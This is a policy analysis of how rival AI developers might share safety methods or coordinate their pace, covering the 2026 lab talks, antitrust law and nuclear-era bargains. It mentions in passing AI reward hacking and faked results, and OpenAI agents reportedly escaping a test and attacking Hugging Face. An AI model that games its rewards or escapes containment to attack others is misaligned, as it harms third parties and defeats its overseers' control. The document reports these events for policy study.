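Training with human feedback spread because it made AI more useful, which probably also made the race between developers worse. It helped turn language models into ChatGPT, whose success led Hassabis to speak of "wartime". Publishing the method in 2017 may still have been right, since a chatbot trained without it would have been less safe, but it also helped every developer build a more competitive product.

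The reasoning that made o3 relatively safe raises the same problem. OpenAI took Anthropic's results as evidence that reasoning helps with both capability and alignment. A careful leader that taught its rivals how to train such models would make the rivals' AI both safer and more capable. Reducing reward hacking has a similar effect, because an AI that stops faking its results gets more real work done, including work on the next AI. This danger is separate from risk compensation.

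Classifiers are much safer to share, since a filter does not make the underlying model more intelligent, but this also makes them less attractive to a rival. Methods that make models more capable spread without anyone's help, while a leader that wants to spread other methods has to make them very cheap, pay for them itself or persuade governments to require them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also judged Anthropic's classifiers, along with other companies' best efforts, to be "entirely inadequate" as protection against existential danger. A classifier mainly stops people from misusing an AI, and may do little to stop a misaligned AI from acting on its own.

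### What American and Chinese developers have shared

American and Chinese developers have shared a lot through publication but, as far as anyone can tell, very little by agreement. Chinese companies can read the published papers on human feedback, classifiers and model testing. Anthropic has published several of the tests it used on OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek or Moonshot could run them without asking. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published weights and detailed training methods, though these mostly help people build capable models.

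Direct contact has been cautious. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. They discussed the risks of AI, but there is no public sign that either side shared a technical method. Relations between the companies have since worsened, and Anthropic's accusations of distillation make an exercise like the one with OpenAI hard to imagine.

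At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined American companies in promising to publish a safety framework. Two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute, neither Z.ai nor its Chinese competitors Alibaba and DeepSeek had published one. The institute did find that Z.ai had built some safety research into its products and that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Z.ai also answered the institute's questions.

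An American company might also hesitate to share a safety method that could make a Chinese military AI more dependable. A safety device can similarly make a nuclear weapon safer to keep without making it less destructive. It is easier to justify sharing tests for dangerous behaviour, because they reveal faults without making the system more obedient.

The institute attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to China's regulations, and criticised Z.ai and Alibaba for leaving the government to deal with the danger from highly advanced AI. If Chinese developers mostly do what the state requires, an American laboratory that wants them to use a safety method may get further by convincing Chinese regulators that it works than by approaching the companies.

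## The 2026 safety talks between leading labs, and antitrust law

In September 2026, the heads of several leading American laboratories began to discuss slowing down together. According to race models, a joint slowdown could reduce the danger much more than exchanging safety methods, which leaves companies free to race at full speed. But an agreement to slow down may be illegal, because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on.

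### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the AI industry to slow the development of its most capable systems until safety research caught up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, says he had two main reasons. The first was that companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, so new models were arriving faster than anyone could learn to make them safe. The second was that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and test their best models before releasing them or using them to train successors, but he did not ask for a halt.

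The plan has three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. ANI also reports that the second step is coordination across the industry, and the third is coordination between countries. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for the second step so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on their pace.

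Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed working through, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination and thought each company should be responsible for making its own products safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces would be enough, since companies could be both safe and fast. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if companies slowed down. President Trump called fears of extinction "a hoax".

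Praising the essay did not commit anyone to anything. The evaluators are the only part of it that companies clearly agreed to adopt, and each company can give them access without talking to its competitors. By early December, no group of laboratories had publicly agreed on a joint limit.

### The talks and the planned standards body

Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. NDTV Profit reported that he compared this to airlines helping each other with safety and said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver. The other two companies did not comment. Lehane did not mention Meta or Musk's company, even though Musk had just endorsed Amodei's essay.

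The three were working on an idea Hassabis proposed in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

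On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch their body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A fuller summary by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
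- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does this, but some planners thought it had too few resources. Candidates to lead SAFA included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was a possible scientific adviser. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

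Membership was also undecided. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments. If one of these developers later built a capable enough model, SAFA's standards might apply to it, and SAFA itself would define "capable enough".

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers, so it is unclear how SAFA could make an unwilling company comply. Without a law behind it, SAFA could at most withhold its approval. FINRA, by contrast, can fine or expel brokers. Those penalties matter because American law requires most firms that sell shares to the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it.

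The labs had first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create one. According to 李's summary, that effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The hold-outs therefore appear to have helped stop a body that might have bound them without their agreement.

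SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December, although its target date had not yet passed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety, which the Associated Press reported was voluntary. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company, so the two main corporate opponents of coordination joined the three that were planning SAFA.

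In December, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies to set deadlines, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will also aim for an independent committee of each board to meet by then to review compliance.

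The accord probably attracted Meta and Nvidia because it requires much less than SAFA would. Each company hires its own auditor and reviews its own compliance, which fits Zuckerberg's view that companies should answer for their own products. The accord also raises little difficulty under antitrust law, since no company has to tell a competitor anything or wait for one. But a company can comply fully with the accord and still race its competitors.

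### The Paris call

In November, six countries and ten companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. According to BetaKit, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

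The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. None of them seems to have given a reason, though Meta's absence is consistent with what Zuckerberg said in September. The call is still open for others to sign, but nobody has explained how anyone would enforce it.

| | September talks and SAFA | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | founders | signed | signed |
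| Google | founder | signed | did not sign |
| Meta | outside at first | signed | did not sign |
| Nvidia | no reported role | signed | not among those named |
| Musk's SpaceX and xAI | no reported role | signed | not among those named |
| Mistral, Cohere | no reported role | not a signatory | signed |
| Chinese developers | no reported role | not signatories | not among those named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in everything. Mistral is the most interesting signatory of the Paris call, because it publishes open-weight models and received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. So a developer that careful companies might have dismissed was willing to promise testing and shutdowns, at least when the promise was hard to enforce.

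Unlike the other hold-outs, the Chinese developers do not appear to have refused any of these offers, and there is no public sign that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic invited them to the talks. The three American companies were already cooperating to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, according to an April Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

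### What competitors may agree on

The main American law on agreements between competitors is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it, so OpenAI could pause training after the Hugging Face attack without asking anyone. The law becomes relevant when two competitors agree to slow down.

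Courts treat the clearest violations, such as price fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Exchanging technical safety information usually passes this test. An analysis published by Mondaq suggests a 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model. In it, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies were unlikely to get into trouble for sharing information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures and effective defences, if the sharing was properly designed. If one bank tells another how to recognise an attack, neither learns the other's prices or product plans, so they compete as before.

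AI developers could share a lot on the same basis, including new jailbreaks, attempts to steal models, and reports of how an AI escaped from a test. Mondaq's analysis puts other subjects closer to the line: how capable a rival's next model is, how much it is investing in training, and when it will release the result. A rough ranking, from the safest conduct to the riskiest, might be:

| What the laboratories do | Legal risk |
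|---|---|
| One pauses without consulting the others | very low |
| They warn each other about an attack or a flaw | low |
| They test each other's released models | low |
| They agree on a common safety test | depends on who can take part and what failing means |
| They tell each other their release dates or training budgets | high |
| They agree not to train or release above a limit | highest |

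An agreement on pace is riskier because it reduces what customers can buy, at least for a time. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. To make it work, the companies would also have to exchange plans that could help them coordinate prices. A slowdown can even delay safety improvements. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

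Such an agreement would also be hard to defend on safety grounds. A society of engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because competitors can't justify restraining trade by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's argument for joint limits is similar, since he thinks competition leads companies to build AI too quickly. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views, cites the engineers' case as a possible obstacle to weighing lost competition against safety.

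Labs might do better to argue that customers want a tested product, and that testing it together requires a short delay. A court might accept this argument for a delay of a few weeks while several companies fix the same flaw. An open-ended limit on how capable AI may become would be much harder to defend.

The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe needs no contract, because a company may lawfully respond to what its rival does in public. But pacing is more stable when each company can see the other's unreleased systems, which is the information that competitors are least free to exchange under antitrust law. A court that found them exchanging it could infer a secret agreement.

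Amodei's evaluators might partly solve this. An evaluator working inside two companies could confirm publicly that each was keeping its own promise, without telling either about the other's unreleased models. The companies would still have to make their promises separately. If the evaluator carried proposals between them until they settled on the same limit, a court could treat that as an agreement too.

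The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps a little. It requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits damages if the companies notify the government first. However, it generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, as pacing would.

The problem predates the 2026 talks. In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield described a tension between competition law, which protects consumers, and the kinds of cooperation researchers had proposed for making AI safer, such as sharing very large profits and assisting other developers. OpenAI's old pledge is an example, because an agreement by one leading lab to leave the market to another would look suspicious to any antitrust lawyer.

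### Whether the laboratories need an exemption

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers, and that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He also doubted that companies asking for both were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) similarly calls the request "a ruse".

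Other current and former officials were friendlier but also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor from the other party, pointed out that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products.

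These answers mostly concern safety information, whereas Amodei had asked for permission to discuss the pace of development, so Kanter's and Ferguson's assurances do not make joint limits legal. They might reply that the law ought to prevent such discussions. OpenAI's claim that it needs no waiver is plausible because Lehane was talking about safety work, not an agreed slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover such a slowdown, so the industry does not seem to think existing law permits everything it might want to do.

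Most of the experts consulted by the Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary, notes that the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none after the comment period closed in May. By September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

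A lab can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. A letter would suit a plan for joint testing but would offer less protection for a slowdown, because customers and state governments could still sue. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, so if a court found that an agreed six-month delay had cost customers $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. Only Congress can remove that risk, and an American exemption would not bind competition authorities in Europe.

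### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress has considered a narrow exemption. On 23 July 2026, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in the Senate. According to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), it would let AI developers share information and coordinate defences against:

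- foreign theft, distillation or misuse of American models;
- cyberattacks on advanced AI systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats that AI makes worse;
- loss of control over an advanced AI.

The bill would still prohibit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to genuine security threats. Its supporters include Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

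The bill would clearly allow OpenAI to tell its competitors how its agents escaped in July. It might also allow the companies to agree to stop similar training for a month, since it covers coordinated responses to a loss of control and a short pause might count as one. But Amodei wants to slow development before anyone loses control, and the bill does not seem to protect a general agreement to do that.

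The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China, which helped make it popular with both parties. But this framing also means the easiest cooperation to legalise is among American companies, against some of the most important hold-outs.

By mid-September, the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person quoted by Bloomberg. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The Senate's version then stalled for other reasons. In July, Democrats had voted against starting debate, citing Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

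In early December, congressional leaders were finishing a compromise. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had agreed to add three bills to it restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and expected to release the text within days. It was not yet clear whether the antitrust exemption had survived.

The same defence bill could extend a 2015 law that gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The House's version of the bill would keep it in force through 2035.

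### A cartel, or common rules?

Smaller competitors have accused the leading labs of using safety to shut them out. The day after Amodei's essay, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs rules, but objected to those companies deciding who writes them and whose interests they protect. *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may pass it.

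Companies have faced antitrust claims over safety standards before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that holds electrical wires inside buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, and they recruited people to join the association that wrote the code and paid for them to attend its annual meeting, where plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that the steel companies' conduct was not exempt from antitrust law. It accepted that private safety standards can be good for competition if they are based on expert judgement and the rules stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

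Open-weight models could end up in the same position as plastic conduit. If SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could comply for the models they keep on their own computers, but a company that publishes its weights could not. The rule would remove a type of competitor but also address a real danger, so its effect on competition would not be enough to show that it was a pretext. Stronger evidence would be who wrote the rule and whether independent experts would have chosen it.

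The cost of compliance raises a similar problem. If testing and auditing a model costs $30 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $30 billion, but 10% for one earning $300 million. SAFA could spare most small companies by exempting weaker models, but a small company with a very powerful model would still have to comply. That company is the most able to challenge the leaders, and it is also the later developer that most needs safety testing. The leaders could resolve much of this conflict by paying for its tests. Hassabis already expected the industry to provide most of the money, so they could contribute according to their revenue.

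The main argument for common rules is that separate ones don't restrain careless developers, who matter most. If every company sets its own standard, as Zuckerberg prefers, a careless company can set a low one, and a careful company that spends months on testing may lose customers to it. In Gan's model, one laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. The charge of forming a cartel is therefore a good reason to give smaller companies votes and a right of appeal, but a weaker reason to reject a common standard.

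The Paris call offers some evidence that this could work. Cohere signed it two months after Gomez's accusation, alongside two of the companies he had accused. He had said he objected to who wrote the rules, and this time governments took part. Signing required little of Cohere, though, so it is hard to know whether the company would accept a standard that could delay its next model.

Lehane's comparison with airlines suggests another way to organise a slowdown. Airlines share reports of accidents and near misses, but they are not allowed to agree among themselves to fly less. In 2004, when Chicago's O'Hare airport had too many flights, the federal aviation regulator used its legal power to call the airlines in to discuss reductions. It negotiated with them separately and then set a limit of 88 scheduled arrivals an hour. The airlines did not have to trust each other's promises, and the limit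 did not require all of them to volunteer.

No American agency has comparable power over the pace of AI development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting an AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. Such a law would apply to Meta and xAI as well as to the companies in the September talks. The reported changes do not include a limit on speed, and Trump, who opposes new restrictions on AI, could veto the bill.

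## Nuclear technology offered in exchange for restraint

No American law can bind Chinese developers, and the laboratories in the 2026 talks do not seem to have invited them. A leader that wanted their restraint would probably have to offer their government something. Governments have offered nuclear technology in exchange for restraint since 1946, and historians know a good deal about which governments accepted, which refused, and which took the technology and built a bomb anyway.

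### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a United Nations commission with an American plan for controlling them. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Under licence, countries could still run research reactors and, to some extent, produce power.

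This would have made inspection simpler. Any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would have broken the rules, so inspectors would not have had to work out what a government intended to do with it.

The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its knowledge. But the order mattered:

1. Countries would agree on a treaty, and the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
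2. The United States would release information and hand over control of its nuclear activities in stages.
3. Once the controls were working and punishments for violations were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishments, although the UN Charter gave the five great powers a veto. His version made punishment automatic, which according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005) went much further than the earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

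Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones. The Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Americans were rapidly sending their soldiers home and thought Soviet troops threatened Europe, so they would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls, according to a history by OSTI, a US government science office.

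Moving in stages can help two rivals who distrust each other, because neither loses much if the other cheats at any one step. It worked less well here because the two sides' concessions were so different. If the deal had collapsed halfway, the United States could have built more bombs, but foreign inspectors would still have known what they had learned about Soviet mines and factories.

The commission approved the plan on 31 December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, so the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

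Better terms might not have changed this. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's files to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. They accepted international inspection in principle after one of their scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak without it. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons either.

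The American knowledge was also worth less than it seemed, because Soviet spies had already obtained much of it. The Soviet Union could therefore refuse the offer and still catch up within a few years.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. That December, President Eisenhower proposed *Atoms for Peace*, a programme to supply reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use nuclear technology peacefully. Unlike Baruch's plan, it did not require them to hand their nuclear industries to an international authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promoted civilian uses and inspected some of the sites.

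The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons renounced them and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

By the end of 1968, 56 countries had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Breaking Defense. About 190 eventually joined, making it the most widely accepted offer of its kind. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

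It is hard to tell how much of this restraint resulted from the offer of nuclear technology. Most of the countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never been close to building a bomb. West Germany and Japan could have built one, but the United States had promised to defend them. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, as its leaders prepared to end apartheid and its wars in the region wound down. Civilian reactors do not seem to have been the main reason for restraint in any of these cases.

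Suppliers often had other aims as well. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that suppliers mostly used the agreements to strengthen useful political relationships, and found very little evidence that concern about the spread of nuclear weapons determined who got help. Much of the trade therefore went to friendly countries, whether or not they were the most likely to build a bomb.

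Three of the four nuclear-armed hold-outs never joined the treaty, and the fourth left it. All of them had received civilian help.

| Country | Treaty | Civilian help | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | never joined | Canadian research reactor, American heavy water | first test in 1974 |
| Pakistan | never joined | American research reactor, Canadian power reactor | first tests in 1998 |
| Israel | never joined | small American research reactor | probably since the late 1960s, never officially confirmed |
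| North Korea | joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Soviet research reactor | first test in 2006 |

Some of the reactors in the table did not contribute to bombs. Israel probably made its plutonium in a different reactor, which France secretly helped build, and Pakistan relied mainly on uranium enrichment technology that one of its engineers had taken from the Netherlands.

In 1994, the United States also promised to arrange two power reactors and supply fuel oil for North Korea if it froze its plutonium production. The freeze lasted about eight years. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed before the reactors were finished. The offer delayed one route to a bomb while North Korea explored another. An AI developer might similarly stop the training runs that inspectors can see and continue elsewhere.

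In 2008, the main suppliers agreed to civilian nuclear trade with India even though it had tested weapons and still refused to join the treaty. India opened more of its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons programme. This may have been better than leaving those reactors uninspected, but it also showed other governments that an important enough country can hold out for better terms.

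### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s for peaceful purposes. The United States had provided heavy water for it on the same condition. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. Canada disagreed and stopped its nuclear cooperation, but it could not take back the plutonium or what Indian scientists had learned.

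India's case might be typical. Using data from 1945 to 2000, Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. In a summary for the Council on Foreign Relations, he added that the effect was especially strong if a country had an international crisis after receiving the help. He argues that civilian help makes a weapons program cheaper and more likely to succeed, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to start one.

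However, governments may have asked for civilian help because they already wanted a bomb. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, argues this in the interview *How Nations Go Nuclear*. He says that India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, knew the reactor could help make a bomb, and that Sweden and Switzerland both used nuclear energy to explore building weapons. If Narang is right, refusing to help would not have removed their interest in weapons.

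*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) also responded to Fuhrmann's article. In his own research, Kroenig blames proliferation on a narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs and plants for making bomb material. This distinction matters because a leader could offer ordinary reactors and withhold that narrower help.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller agrees that a nuclear energy programme gives a country more of the skills it needs for a bomb, but he thinks two political effects largely offset this. The programme attracts foreign attention, so other countries are more likely to discover secret weapons work. A country that depends on imported fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

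India's case suggests that Narang and Fuhrmann can both be partly right. Nehru's interest in a bomb may have come before the reactor, but India still needed plutonium, and the reactor produced it. A supplier should therefore ask both whether its help would make a country want a bomb and whether it would let a country that already wants one get it sooner. Miller's argument also depends on other countries being willing to punish violations, and in India's case that willingness did not always last.

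### Locks for an adversary's weapons

A government can also share technology that makes a rival's existing weapons less dangerous. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, since a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet bomb could have started a nuclear war.

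Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, asked why such transfers happen only in some cases. He argued that they depend on the complexity of the device as well as a shared interest in avoiding accidents. A rival may need only the basic idea behind a simple device, but a complex one requires engineers to work together closely, which could reveal how their own weapons work. They can do this only if the rivals' technical communities have learned to trust each other.

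The early locks were fairly simple. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior lawyer at the US Defense Department, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would adopt it. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

Later locks were more closely built into the weapons. When Chinese scientists asked for help with them in the 1990s, the United States refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about its own designs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its weapons, mostly on equipment and training for guarding them. It did not provide its own locks, and Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

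American and Russian laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material in the 1990s. Their scientists visited one another, and both governments wanted the help to continue. Protecting the material was also easier to discuss than weapon design, because a better fence or a more accurate inventory reveals little about a bomb.

Similarly, some AI safety methods are probably easier to share than others. A paper can pass on a general idea, but the cheaper safeguard classifiers have to be fitted to each model. A rival might also suspect that a foreign safety tool contains a back door, as Pakistan did with foreign nuclear safety technology. An AI company could reduce this fear by publishing the tool's code and letting the rival train it privately.

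Governments could use the locks without disarming, so the locks could reduce the danger even from a government that had rejected every offer to give up its weapons. They could not stop a leader who wanted to use those weapons. Similarly, methods that make an AI obey its owner could reduce the danger from a developer that refuses to hold back, but they would not stop an owner who wanted to use the AI to cause harm.

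### Paying weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, tens of thousands of people who knew how to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons suddenly became poor. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that some of them would sell their knowledge to Iran or North Korea, so they began paying for civilian research. This work ran alongside the programmes, described by the Arms Control Association, to secure and dismantle weapons. Much of the money for scientists went through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow.

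Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, examined whether the grants worked. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied and been turned down, and 38% had never applied. Ball and Gerber then compared their willingness to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea:

| Scientists | Would consider working there |
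|---|---|
| Received a Western grant | 12% |
| Did not receive one | 25% |
| Everyone, as reported | 21% |

The first two figures imply an average of about 19%, which does not quite match the third, perhaps because some scientists skipped questions. Recipients were still about half as likely to consider going. Of all the scientists, 61% also said that Western money had encouraged Russian researchers to do more work with non-military uses.

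The grants may not have caused the whole difference, because they weren't awarded at random. Scientists who would never work for North Korea may have been keener to apply for Western money, and the best scientists may have won more grants and had better job offers elsewhere. The second explanation is less convincing because good scientists presumably won Russian grants too, and those grants did not make scientists less willing to go, according to an abstract of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. Comparing recipients only with unsuccessful applicants would help, since both groups wanted Western money.

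The survey also missed the main nuclear weapons designers, because Russia's atomic energy ministry did not let the researchers into the institutes that employed them. Scientists with experience of weapons research were no more or less willing to go than others, which makes this gap slightly less worrying. But respondents said what they would consider, not what they had done, and the programme under evaluation paid for the survey.

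Even if the grants halved the number of scientists willing to leave, they may not have halved the danger. Suppose 250 scientists with dangerous knowledge are willing to leave, and each has a 1% chance of actually doing so. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If grants reduce the number willing to 120, the chance is still about 70%. A review from the National Academies warned that one or two people could do serious damage, as Klaus Fuchs did when he gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. It also noted that scientists could pass on information while travelling or over the internet.

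They could also teach without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) reported that specialists from other countries were increasingly coming to former Soviet institutes to learn about weapons. In 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of national security.

A critic in the Lincoln Daily News (2011) argued that the grants had probably cancelled out their own benefits by supporting weapons institutes. A defender replied that even if the grants had helped the Russian military, Iran and North Korea were the greater threat. Funding the institutes was easier to defend when Russia was friendly to the West than it would be now.

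The arrangement also depended on Russia needing the money. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* explains that Russia's security services later gained influence, its nuclear industry did well, and its scientists lost the political power to protect the centre. Russia decided to leave in 2010. AI researchers at leading companies are already rich compared with Soviet scientists in the 1990s, so a grant alone would persuade few of them to change their work.

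### From atoms to chips

Some researchers want a similar bargain for AI. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own most advanced AI developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and preventing countries outside the group from undermining the first two commitments. Controlling exports of AI chips could help with the third.

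The plan therefore gives governments a reason to join but does not rely on everyone joining. The allies would deny hold-outs the hardware they need, at least while those allies dominate the supply chain. Denying hardware would have less effect on a country that already has enough chips or can make its own.

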